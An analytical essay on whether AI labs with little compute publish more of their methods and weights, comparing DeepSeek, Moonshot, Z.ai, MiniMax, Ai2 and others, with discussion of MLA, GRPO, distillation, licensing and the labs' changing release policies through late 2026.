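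Amazon's Ergo overtook Muse Spark Open on Amazon's tests within seven weeks. Peter DeSantis, a senior Amazon executive, said Ergo was close to the latest closed models but not quite as good (Gillin, 2026, *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads*). The gap depends on the task. Ergo scored 65% on the software engineering test, 20 points below Opus 5.5, and 21% on a test of very long tasks, where Opus 5.5 scored 60%.

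Amazon can profit from Ergo without selling access to the best model. It runs a large cloud business and designs its own chips, and it optimised Ergo for those chips, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). It also sells Claude and GPT through the same cloud service. Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, thinks Nvidia and Amazon are trying to turn models into a cheap commodity. Amazon charges $1 per million tokens sent to Ergo and $3 per million tokens it produces. Fried (2026), in *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*, describes the launch as part of a wider race to offer businesses cheaper AI. According to Lambert, customers also wanted an American alternative to Chinese models, so price was not the only form of competition.

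Ergo's architecture is public. TrustList's *Ergo launch* describes 256 specialised sub-networks, eight of which are active at a time, plus one that is always active. Amazon's announcement focuses on test scores, speed and cost rather than training methods. The company was also secretive about how it trained its earlier flagship model. Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* found that Amazon did not name the public datasets it used or disclose how it collected data from the web.

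A company that releases weights can also keep a claim on the revenue they generate. Meta's licence has limited commercial terms that still let many developers use Muse Spark Open for free. Gillin reports that organisations can use, modify and redistribute Amazon's Ergo without licensing charges, but Lambert's co-host, Florian Brand, describes its licence as one of an increasingly common type that shares revenue with the model's developer. Lambert considers it a crucial question whether such licences earn enough for these releases to continue. A published method offers no comparable income unless the company has patented it.

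## The argument that labs with little compute would publish more

When Baidu, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon released model weights, each had other products or better models to sell. A lab with strong researchers but few chips has less to fall back on, but it may also lose less by giving its methods away. The argument that such a lab would publish more has four premises:

1. Labs with little compute can produce valuable methods.
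2. They can't make full use of those methods on their own.
3. Publishing brings them staff, users, money or outside help.
4. What rivals gain from a published method costs these labs less than publishing brings in.

All of these could be true of a frontier lab too. Unless a shortage of compute increases what a lab gains by publishing or reduces what it loses, they give no reason to expect labs with little compute to publish more than labs with plenty.

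### Inventing methods with few chips

Many useful methods took little compute to invent. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates from the original papers how much compute each one took. If nobody had been allowed more than eight H100 chips, researchers could still have developed about half of these innovations. The experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight older chips.

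These requirements are rising. Among innovations that used more than a negligible amount of computation, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year and the amount of hardware grew about 2.1-fold. On that trend, the typical innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s. A lab with a tenth of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would have about 170 times that many.

Barnett's estimates leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing of whether a method still helps in large models. They also cover only published innovations, so they can't show how much compute frontier labs needed for the methods they kept secret.

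University groups have far less compute than any of these companies. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues) examined 650 notable models and found that academic labs built about 65% of the most compute-intensive ones in the early 2010s but only about 10% in the early 2020s. Academics still produce ideas that companies use. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* traces one such idea, a way for a model to handle long texts with less compute, from research in late 2024 to the Kimi K3 model, which the Chinese lab Moonshot AI announced in July 2026.

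A shortage of chips may also push researchers towards efficiency. Barnett expects that researchers with less compute would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for different kinds of innovation. Epoch AI adds that a compute-poor lab can more easily risk trying an unproven technique, because a failed training run costs a frontier lab many times more. In an unconfirmed recording translated in The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, Liang tells investors that American labs haven't learned to cut costs because they don't have to. He also says that exploratory research depends more on ideas than on chips. Because he was raising money, he had a reason to present the shortage as a strength.

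Moonshot says that changes to its architecture, training and data made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as Kimi K2, which came out a year earlier. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold a year across the field. Moonshot's gain was therefore roughly normal, and is little evidence that scarcity speeds up invention.

### Three ways to catch up

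In an essay, Epoch AI asks whether a lab can compete with rivals that have ten times its compute by inventing better methods, copying the rivals' methods or distilling their models. Any of these closes the gap only if it helps the lab more than it helps its rivals.

Epoch AI doubts that labs with little compute invent faster. Frontier labs can run more experiments, including the large ones that show whether a method works at scale. They also pay more. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek, and the difference is still roughly twofold after adjusting for the cost of living. The transformer, reasoning models and much of the work on how performance grows with scale came from Google and OpenAI. Epoch AI accepts that these advances may not have needed much compute, and Barnett's estimate suggests that the transformer didn't.

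The argument for publishing requires a much weaker claim than this. A lab with little compute has something to publish if it sometimes finds a method that others lack, as DeepSeek did with GRPO and MLA, a technique that reduces the memory a model uses while processing text. But if such labs invent less than frontier labs, they could publish a larger share of their methods and still publish fewer in total.

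Copying saves a lab some of the cost of research, but it takes time. Even a lab that understood a rival's method on the day of release might need three months to train a new model with it, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. The copy may also be worse. The academic team's imitation of AlphaFold 2 scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for the original. Frontier labs can also copy poorer labs, most easily when those labs publish.

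Epoch AI considers distillation the most promising of the three. Researchers distilled DeepSeek's R1 into smaller models using about 4 billion tokens of its output, and MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude, if Anthropic's allegations are right. OpenAI's "mini" models suggest that much of a model's ability survives distillation. They probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI guesses from this kind of patchy evidence that distillation lets a lab get several times more out of its compute.

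Distilled models often do worse on questions that need a lot of factual knowledge, and a frontier lab can refuse to sell access to its best model. A lab that wants a strong reasoning model probably also has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning. Epoch AI concludes that the three approaches together probably can't make up for a tenfold gap, but doesn't rule it out.

Kimi K3 came out three months after that essay and did better than the essay might have led readers to expect. Interconnects estimates that it cut the gap between open and closed models to perhaps three to five months, from six to nine, and that distillation contributed little. Interconnects also suggests that catching up takes fewer resources than inventing the next approach, and that Chinese labs could put more of their compute into training because they had fewer users to serve. A lab with little compute can therefore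 come close to the frontier without inventing new approaches faster than the labs ahead of it.

These ways of catching up give a lab different things to publish. Distillation can produce a good model without producing any new method. A lab that copies a rival by working out its secret method has not invented anything, but it reveals the method to everyone else if it publishes its own version. The rival gains little because it already has the method. Followers may therefore do more to make methods public than their record of invention suggests.

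### Using a method without enough compute

In the earlier example, a 1% saving on compute was worth $33 million a month to Anthropic, so it would publish the method only if it expected the secret to last less than two months. At a lab that spends a tenth as much on compute, the saving is $3.3 million a month. If publishing would still bring in $60 million, the smaller lab should publish whenever it expects the secret to last less than 18 months. The smaller lab may gain less from a paper, but its gain would have to fall to $6 million before the two labs had the same break-even point.

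This is the best reason to expect labs with little compute to publish more, but the calculation includes only the money a method saves, not the lab's position among its rivals.

A lab short of compute may also have ideas it can't test. According to Interconnects, Moonshot's researchers were shocked by the suggestion that an average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand H100s to use. A lab gains nothing from an idea it lacks the time or chips to try, so it seems to lose little by publishing it. But the lab can't tell how much it is giving away, because some methods prove valuable only in large experiments.

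The shortage is most visible when a lab has to serve users. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of capacity. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told the magazine that releasing the weights lets a lab use computing capacity that other companies have already paid for. Those companies need the weights and the code to run them, but they don't need to know how Moonshot trained the model.

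Instead of giving away a method it can't fully use, a lab could rent more chips, license the method or sell the whole company. Licensing is difficult because, as the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962, a buyer can't judge an idea without seeing it and has no need to pay after seeing it. A patent would solve that problem in principle, but the owner would struggle to find out whether rivals were using the method in their training runs. Selling the company avoids both problems, because the buyer gets the researchers as well.

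### What publishing brings to a small lab

A compute-poor lab can use the freedom to publish to attract recruits. It may also gain more than a frontier lab from outside help, because it has fewer staff. A Moonshot developer quoted in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025) said that within 24 hours of Kimi K2's release, outsiders had adapted it to run on Apple's computers and compressed it to use less memory. Moonshot didn't have the staff to do this. The developer's first reason for openness was reputation, since K2 would have attracted much less attention as a closed service.

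Releasing a model can also steer other people's research towards it. Google released BERT, an early language model, in 2018. At one leading conference, Besiroglu and colleagues counted 20 papers on BERT or its relatives in 2019 and 65 in 2021. Habibi (2025) found in *Open Sourcing GPTs* that researchers who worked on language models became more active after Meta released the first LLaMA.

All of these benefits came from releasing weights. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) describes theories in which companies open their products to cut costs or to reach customers who care about price, and weights suit both purposes better than a training method does. Publishing only the method brings fewer benefits. Other labs may test it at a scale the inventor can't afford, and new recruits may arrive already knowing how to use it. Publishing also shows investors what the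 team can do.

A lab learns from other labs' experiments only if they report the results, so Moonshot learns nothing when a frontier lab tests one of its ideas and keeps the results secret. Alibaba and Nvidia have both adopted architectures related to the one in Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to Interconnects. If they publish what they learn, Moonshot gets the results of large experiments without having to run them.

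### What rivals gain

Suppose one lab has 1 unit of compute and its rival has 10. The first lab discovers a method that triples its effective compute, so it can train models as if it had 3 units.

| Situation | Poor lab's effective compute | Rival's effective compute | Rival's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 1 | 10 | 10 times |
| Poor lab keeps the method secret | 3 | 10 | 3.3 times |
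| Poor lab publishes, and the rival also gains threefold | 3 | 30 | 10 times |
| Poor lab publishes, and the rival gains fivefold | 3 | 50 | 16.7 times |
| Poor lab publishes, but the rival already had an equivalent method | 3 | 10 | 3.3 times |

Publishing can therefore leave the poor lab as far behind its rival as it was before the discovery, or further. If the rival gains less than threefold, perhaps because it already has part of the method, the poor lab still ends up closer than before. But publishing leaves it further behind than secrecy would, unless the rival gains nothing.

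A rival with more compute gains more from a published method than the lab with little compute does if the method works better at larger scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested whether a method's benefit depends on scale in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small transformers and LSTMs, the type of model that transformers replaced. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level.

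Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much such a method would help a richer rival. They measure the avoidable part of a model's error, which more training could remove. In their transformers this fell in proportion to compute^−0.093. The two levels of performance correspond to avoidable errors of 3.4 and 2.5, so a transformer needed about (3.4/2.5)^(1/0.093), or 27, times as much compute to reach the better one. Over that range the transformer's advantage grew 3.7-fold, and at that rate it would grow about 2.5-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. If a method like this tripled the poor lab's effective compute, it would multiply that of a rival with ten times the compute by more than seven. Publishing it would therefore widen the gap in effective compute from 10 times to about 25.

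Most methods aren't like this. Gundlach and colleagues found that several improvements to the transformer since 2017 and a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) helped about equally at every scale they tested. Publishing one of these would restore the tenfold gap. But by their extrapolation, most of the progress up to 2023 came from the few changes that do depend on scale. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data made up 88% of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that developers with large budgets have benefited most from better algorithms.

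The evidence comes from models with at most 29 million parameters, and the 88% depends on extending the curves to training runs about a million times larger. The study also leaves out reasoning models. It is good evidence that some methods favour labs with more compute, but a lab can't use it to work out whether its latest discovery is one of them.

A wider gap in compute also matters less than its size suggests, because each further increase in compute improves a model by less. With the same exponent of −0.093, the rival's avoidable error would be 11% lower than the poor lab's if the poor lab kept the method secret, 19% lower if publication restored the tenfold gap and 23% lower if the gap grew to 16.7 times. The method would reduce the poor lab's avoidable error by about 10% in all three cases.

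MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026) summarises a study that takes this reasoning further. The researchers compared a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year. The richer developer pulls ahead at first, but the difference in error eventually shrinks, because returns to compute diminish while cheaper hardware and better algorithms help both. The assumption about algorithms matters a great deal here, because better algorithms reach everyone only if developers publish them or fail to keep them secret, and some of the most important ones may help rich developers more. The researchers also accept that small differences can have large effects when systems compete directly.

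Efficient methods can be useful to a lab even if they don't improve its rank. GovAI's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* describes how they let more developers reach a given level of ability, though those with the most compute can still build more advanced models. A lab with little compute that wants to offer a useful product may care more about reaching that level than about how far it is behind the leader.

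However, the lab's closest competitors may be other labs with little compute. Against a lab that also has 1 unit of compute, a secret method gives it a threefold lead, and publishing the method removes that lead completely. In the unconfirmed recording, Liang says that far too many companies in China are building large models and that only three or four will remain in real competition. A lab that expects so few to remain has good reason to keep its methods secret from similar labs.

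### When publishing still pays

Liang also said in an interview quoted by UTS (2025) that DeepSeek loses nothing by publishing its papers and code, because secrecy gives only brief protection and the company's value lies in its team. This can be nearly true under some conditions.

A lab gives up little by publishing a secret that its rivals would soon rediscover, and this may apply especially to a lab with little compute, because its rivals can run more experiments. In the model of software progress described earlier, speed is proportional to compute^0.45, so a rival with ten times the compute would work about 2.8 times as fast. If rediscovery speeds up by the same factor, the rival would rediscover the lab's secrets in about a third of the time the lab would need to rediscover the rival's.

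A lab can also compete on price or reach instead of on having the best model. Björkegren cites research on one online marketplace where the share of open models changed with their price and ability relative to closed ones, so a model can win users without being the best. But if a lab can charge less because it has found a cheaper way to train or run its models, publishing that method helps its rivals match its price.

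A lab that wants funding or a buyer has to show that its researchers are good. Investors can judge a paper, or ask experts to, more easily than they can judge unpublished work. The lab doesn't have to reveal everything, and a buyer will pay more if the lab still has methods or know-how that nobody else has.

Finally, outsiders may run experiments that the lab lacks the compute to run. This helps most with methods whose value shows only at large scale, but those methods are also the most likely to help a rival with more compute pull ahead. The lab benefits overall only if it can use what the outsiders learn.

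Each of these reasons would lead a lab to publish different things and to stop at a different point.

| Reason for publishing | What the lab would publish | When it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets are short-lived | Methods that rivals are close to finding, soon after its own model is out | When rivals take longer to catch up |
| It competes on price or reach | Weights and the code to run them, with fewer training methods | When it can serve the demand itself, or when other hosts take too much of its revenue |
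| It wants funding or a buyer | Impressive results, mostly before a deal | After the deal |
| Outsiders run experiments for it | Unfinished ideas, with training code | When it can afford the experiments, or when outsiders stop reporting their results |

Habibi found that, among major language models released up to about the start of 2024, large technology companies were about 20% more likely than other for-profit developers to release a model openly, after controlling for other differences. These data don't support a simple rule that poorer labs are more open. A model that scored ten points higher than the best open model on a 100-point test was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be released openly. In Habibi's theoretical model, a small company keeps its model closed because it needs the revenue, a company that owns most of the products that could use the model needs little outside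 help, and companies in between are the most open.

Habibi measures a company's size by its share of those products, not its compute, and he studies the release of models rather than the publication of methods. His data also end before DeepSeek released R1. Still, a lab with little compute is often short of money too, and his model shows how a need for revenue can outweigh the benefits of openness.

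If a shortage of compute makes a lab publish, the lab should publish less once the shortage ends. With ten times the compute, the break-even point for the smaller lab in the comparison with Anthropic would fall from 18 months to less than two. The lab could also test its own ideas and serve its own users, so it would need less outside help.

A need for revenue could have the same effect while the lab is still short of compute. A better reputation may take years to bring in income, and a lab with impatient shareholders needs it sooner. The lab might restrict its weights before its methods, because released weights compete directly with the service it sells. Willison (2026) notes that Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 already requires some commercial users to sign a separate agreement.

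DeepSeek will be a useful test of this argument. When ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* described the lab as fully funded by Liang's hedge fund, DeepSeek had no plans to raise outside money. By June 2026 it was raising billions of dollars and considering a public offering, according to The Information (2026). Liang has called openness more a matter of culture than of business, and TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reports that he told investors open research would come before profit. If culture is the main reason for its openness, DeepSeek should keep publishing its methods after it has more chips and outside shareholders. If its openness depended on having few chips and a patient owner, it should start to withhold the methods that save it the most compute.

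## What labs with little compute have done

Labs with strong researchers and little compute have made very different choices about what to publish. The table compares eight of them. It covers the four Chinese labs up to early December 2026 and the other four up to the end of 2025. Z.ai is the international name of Zhipu AI, and Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, is an American non-profit. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines in 2025. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024.

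| Lab | Compute relative to the frontier | Methods published | Weights | Code | Data | Source of money | Changes of course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | About a twentieth, by its founder's account | Many, for architecture and training | Yes | For running models, plus some training tools | No | Founder's hedge fund; outside investors from 2026 | Safety conditions on weights from December 2026 |
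| Moonshot | Undisclosed; too little to meet demand in July 2026 | Architecture and optimiser | Yes | Partial | No | Investors and customers | Flagships closed until 2025, then open |
| Z.ai | Under a tenth | Architecture and reinforcement learning | Most models | Includes a reinforcement learning framework | No | Shareholders and subscribers | Closed flagship in 2024, open in 2025, mixed in 2026 |
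| MiniMax | Under a tenth | Architecture and reinforcement learning | Yes, sometimes after a delay | Partial | No | Shareholders and customers | Closed until January 2025, then open |
| Mistral | Probably under a tenth | Some | Some models | Mostly for running models | No | Investors and business customers | Open in 2023, closed flagship in 2024, open flagship in December 2025 |
| Ai2 | Far under a tenth | Nearly all | Yes | Yes, including training | Yes | Donations and grants | None |
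| Thinking Machines | Probably under a tenth | Fine-tuning and running models | None of its own | For fine-tuning | No | Investors and customers | None |
| Safe Superintelligence | Probably under a tenth | None | None | None | None | Investors | None |

The compute column is the least reliable, because none of these labs publishes a full account of its chips. All eight probably still fall into the same compute class, but they range from publishing nearly everything to publishing nothing.

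Ai2 is the only one of these labs that releases its training data, and it has no commercial model to protect. Thinking Machines, unusually, publishes methods but not weights. Its early research posts covered topics such as fine-tuning a model cheaply by training a small set of added parameters. It sells a service for fine-tuning other companies' open models, and the posts make that service more useful without explaining how to build a frontier model.

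### The methods DeepSeek published

DeepSeek has published more influential methods than any other lab in the table, and most of its best-known ones save memory or compute.

DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention, or MLA, with its V2 model in May 2024. As a transformer processes a text, it stores two sets of numbers for every earlier word, so the memory it needs grows with the length of the text. MLA compresses them into one short vector per word, stores only that, and later recovers what it needs from the vector. This cut memory use to 5–13% of what the usual design needs, according to a 2024 interview with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, translated by ChinaTalk. The idea came from a young researcher who had been studying how earlier versions of attention had evolved. DeepSeek then gave it a dedicated team, which took months to make it work.

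DeepSeek combined MLA with an architecture that uses only a few of its many small sub-networks at a time, and offered V2 at 1 yuan per million tokens, about a seventieth of the price of GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent soon cut their prices. Liang said he had not expected this, because the big companies' costs were much higher than his. Rivals with enough money could therefore match DeepSeek's price before they had its method, so keeping MLA secret would have prolonged only DeepSeek's cost advantage.

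GRPO, which DeepSeek published in February 2024, makes reinforcement learning cheaper. The standard technique at the time trained a second model, often as large as the first, to predict how well an answer would score. GRPO does without the second model. The model being trained answers the same problem several times, and each answer's reward r becomes a relative score:

A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

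Suppose two of eight answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the other six earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes answers like the right ones more likely.

Competitors adopted both methods. Moonshot used MLA in Kimi K2, Alibaba used GRPO to train its Qwen3 models, and Mistral used a modified GRPO for Magistral, its first reasoning model. Z.ai's GLM-5 used a later DeepSeek technique, published in September 2025, that limits the model's attention to the most relevant parts of a long text. ChinaTalk also mentions a former OpenAI employee who applied V2's training setup to his own models.

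Frontier labs may have used these methods too, but they disclose too little for outsiders to tell. The known adopters are mostly DeepSeek's closest competitors, including Moonshot. In October 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on an independent index of model ability, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53. Willison (2026) writes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no open-weight model had come so close to the top before. MLA can explain only a small part of Moonshot's success, but DeepSeek did help a rival that became a leading open-weight developer.

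DeepSeek also released the code for several of its internal tools for training and running models in February 2025, and on 2 December 2026 it released the code that runs its models on Huawei's Ascend chips in its live service. According to *DeepSeek再开源，这次又突破了什么？* (2026), a news report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, the second release leaves out some of what a complete service needs. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at a Chinese industry institute, told the newspaper that DeepSeek had not yet published, for example, the distributed cache that lets the service reuse earlier calculations.

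According to DeepSeek's figures, 97.2% of the input to its service came from the cache. The average request contained about 98,400 tokens, so only about 2,800 needed fresh processing. DeepSeek has released code that makes Huawei's chips more useful to everyone, but it has not released all of its caching system, which provides one of its largest savings in compute. It may be protecting an advantage, or the cache may have been harder to separate from its internal systems.

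### Liang Wenfeng's reasons

In the 2024 interview, Liang argued that DeepSeek loses nothing by publishing because secrets don't last. He also said that technical staff take pride in seeing others follow their work, and that a company earns respect by contributing. He thought Chinese firms had spent 30 years building on other people's technology and should start contributing some of their own. When the interviewer pointed out that OpenAI and Mistral had moved from open to closed, he replied that DeepSeek would not.

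Liang made similar arguments two years later, during DeepSeek's first outside fundraising, at a meeting with investors that The Low Down dates to May 2026. A transcript began to circulate in July, but DeepSeek has not confirmed it. In the transcript, Liang says that the company works with about a twentieth of the compute of its American rivals, and that the gap in talent is also due to compute. Reuters, citing a Chinese report on the transcript, adds that he expected to keep the most advanced models open and saw no conflict between openness and making money.

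He thinks secrets are short-lived and that publishing brings benefits inside and outside the company. He also told investors that no model company could take most of the industry's profit, so he thinks a secret is worth little even while it lasts. Anyone who agrees would publish even without a commitment to openness. But he also said that companies with good control of their costs would earn somewhat more than others, which is a reason to keep cost-saving methods secret.

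DeepSeek's published methods may also cover a shrinking part of its work. In the transcript, Liang said that half of the core researchers were labelling data, and that high-quality labelled data was the main gap between DeepSeek and American labs in the later stages of training. DeepSeek withholds its training data, so if more of its progress comes from data, readers will learn less from its papers about why its models improve.

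Liang could act on his beliefs because he controlled the money. His hedge fund paid for DeepSeek until 2026, when the company raised 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) and he provided 40% of it. Reuters gives a valuation of about $52 billion, at which the outside investors would own only about 8% of the company. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that Liang was so angry about the leak that he paused another funding round and postponed plans for a stock market listing.

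DeepSeek also has income that doesn't depend on secrecy. It lets anyone use its weights commercially for free, but many businesses prefer to pay DeepSeek to run the models for them. In February 2025 DeepSeek calculated that its service would bring in about $562,000 a day if it billed all use, including free use, at R1's standard price, but it said actual revenue was substantially lower. Liang suggested to investors that business customers might bring in a few hundred million dollars in 2026.

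It is less certain that DeepSeek was short of compute when it chose openness. It publicly acknowledged having 10,000 A100 chips, which are about a third as fast as H100s, while one analyst guessed it had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. If OpenAI's compute grew steadily between Epoch AI's estimates for 2023 and 2025, it had the equivalent of about 420,000 H100s at the end of 2024. DeepSeek would then have had less than 1% of OpenAI's compute by its own figure, or about 12% by the analyst's. In the interview, Liang said money had never been the problem, but export bans on advanced chips were. He also estimated the best Chinese labs needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones for the same result, because their architectures and use of data were both only half as efficient.

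### DeepSeek's conditions for releasing weights

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published rules for deciding which weights to release. It will compare each new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed models on four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control.

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's release conditions depend on how capable a model is in four areas. A model that is weaker than the best open model in an area can go through the standard release process. If it matches or beats the best open model, DeepSeek must analyse and reduce the risks, test it without the safety filters that protect the online service, and get approval from an ethics committee. If it reaches the level of the leading closed models in any area,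 DeepSeek can't publish the weights without documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin.

DeepSeek's openness about weights now depends partly on its trailing American labs. While they lead by a wide margin, most of its models should easily pass its safety review. If it catches up, it will need much stronger evidence to release its best model, which is also the one it would profit most from keeping secret. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company relies on expert judgement rather than numerical limits and has not committed to publishing its full analyses of safety margins. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether it withheld a model for safety or competitive reasons.

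As both reports describe them, the rules cover weights and online services but not papers, so DeepSeek could keep a model closed and still explain how it built the model.

Moonshot dealt with a similar risk by removing hacking data before it released the model's weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

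The interviewers in 2024 described DeepSeek as an exception among China's seven large-model start-ups because it had put open source ahead of commercial plans. Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax kept their flagship models closed that year. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the Chinese industry spent the year trying to match its impact with open models, according to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*. Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax released the weights of flagship models during 2025.

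In spring 2026 Alibaba offered the new models Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only through its cloud service, and Z.ai kept GLM-5-Turbo closed. ChinaTalk explained that the companies needed revenue. Gulf investors had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Zhipu, compared with about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. The Chinese government had praised open source in policy documents but had not funded it. ChinaTalk expected companies to keep opening smaller models to attract foreign users and robotics firms, but thought this couldn't pay for very large data centres.

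The change was more gradual than this account suggests. Alibaba had already kept Qwen3-Max, its largest model, closed in September 2025, and Z.ai had released the weights of the main GLM-5 model in February 2026.

Z.ai changed direction again within months. In June it released the weights of GLM-5.2, and its share price jumped, according to Chang (2026), in *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*. The company also sold a subscription to its models for a tenth of the price of Anthropic's premium plans, while American companies were raising their prices. If investors reward an open release, a company's need for money can be a reason to open its models as well as to close them.

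In July Moonshot released the weights of its flagship, Kimi K3. On 23 October it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as a paid service and promised the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that they were out by 5 November. For nearly two weeks, everyone who wanted the new model had to buy access from Moonshot. Such a delay makes sense if demand is greatest at launch, because the company can earn revenue from that demand before competing hosts offer the model.

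MiniMax is following a similar plan with its new flagship, M4, launched on 3 December 2026. At launch the company had published a technical report but neither weights nor a licence, according to *MiniMax M4 출시* (2026), a Korean summary. *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, says the company plans to release the weights within weeks. OpenAI, by contrast, released the weights of gpt-oss but little of its training method.

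A shortage of hardware also influenced the research behind M4. MiniMax says it had too little of the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip, so it designed a form of attention that needs a quarter as much of this memory per token as its predecessor. M4 keeps most of its record of a long text on ordinary storage drives and fetches the parts it needs in advance. MiniMax publicly described this design and its reinforcement learning algorithm. It also reported that one Huawei chip running M4 produced three times as much text as one of Nvidia's best chips running Kimi K3.1. That comparison involves two different models and holds only at an output speed of 100 tokens a second for each user. In MiniMax's chart, M4 on Huawei's chip falls behind DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models on Nvidia's at speeds above about 130 tokens a second.

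Z.ai became harder to classify. In August it launched GLM-5.3 by subscription, promised to release the weights, and used open-source tools for reinforcement learning, according to ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026). Later that month it released the weights of a smaller version. But when it added GLM-5.4 to its subscription service on 23 November, it had not published the model's architecture, size or test results, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). Z.ai may still release these details and the weights, as it has released the weights of other models.

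Alibaba launched its best model, the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen4-Max, on 16 November and has kept its weights closed. It had already released closed models in 2025 and spring 2026, though *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts Qwen4-Max with earlier Qwen flagships. Alibaba said it would open the small and medium-sized Qwen4 models in turn (钛媒体, *阿里正式发布Qwen4*), and it released the first within three weeks.

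Alibaba has been more open with its methods than with its flagship model. In August it open-sourced a small model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, as a preview of Qwen4's architecture, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen to open-source Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, previewing Qwen4 architecture* (2026). Rivals could therefore study the main features of the design almost three months before Alibaba sold the closed flagship, but they could not study the details of how Alibaba scaled up or trained the flagship.

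### Compute, money, beliefs or country

Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax kept their best models closed in 2024 and opened their flagships in 2025. They were short of chips in both years, so a shortage of compute does not explain the change. In between, DeepSeek became famous for an open model. The three companies' decision looks more like a response to competition, in which an unknown company had to be open to get the same attention.

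The shortage of compute explains much of what these labs publish. MLA, GRPO and MiniMax's new attention design all save memory or computation, as one would expect from researchers short of both. The shortage also helps explain why Moonshot, which couldn't serve all its customers itself, released Kimi K3's weights. Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business and has less need of other companies' chips, keeps its flagship model closed.

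A lab's source of money affects its openness most at the extremes. Ai2 relies on donations and grants that pay for open research, so it gains little from secrecy. The pattern is weaker among companies. Alibaba, which has large profits from other businesses, has kept its top models closed more consistently than Moonshot or MiniMax, although ChinaTalk's explanation implies that the companies most in need of revenue would be the most closed. A company with a cloud service may find it easier to make money from a closed model, so the opportunity to earn revenue may matter as much as the need for it.

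Public shareholders have not forced MiniMax into secrecy either. It is listed in Hong Kong and still published a technical report on the day it launched M4. *MiniMax发布旗舰模型M4* (刘, 2026) reports that its shares rose by more than 19% that day, but MiniMax launched the model in the evening, after the market had closed, so the rise was at most a response to expectations. Z.ai also has public shareholders, and if its silence about GLM-5.4 lasts, that would fit better with the idea that such shareholders favour secrecy.

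The beliefs of DeepSeek's owner, Liang, best explain why it published before openness had made any Chinese lab famous. Liang promised in 2024 to stay open, and DeepSeek's conduct since then is better evidence than his words alone, because founders often describe a profitable strategy as a principle. DeepSeek has kept publishing although it became famous, gained strong competitors and took outside money, any of which could have changed what was profitable. But it took the outside money only a few months ago, and the effect may take longer to appear.

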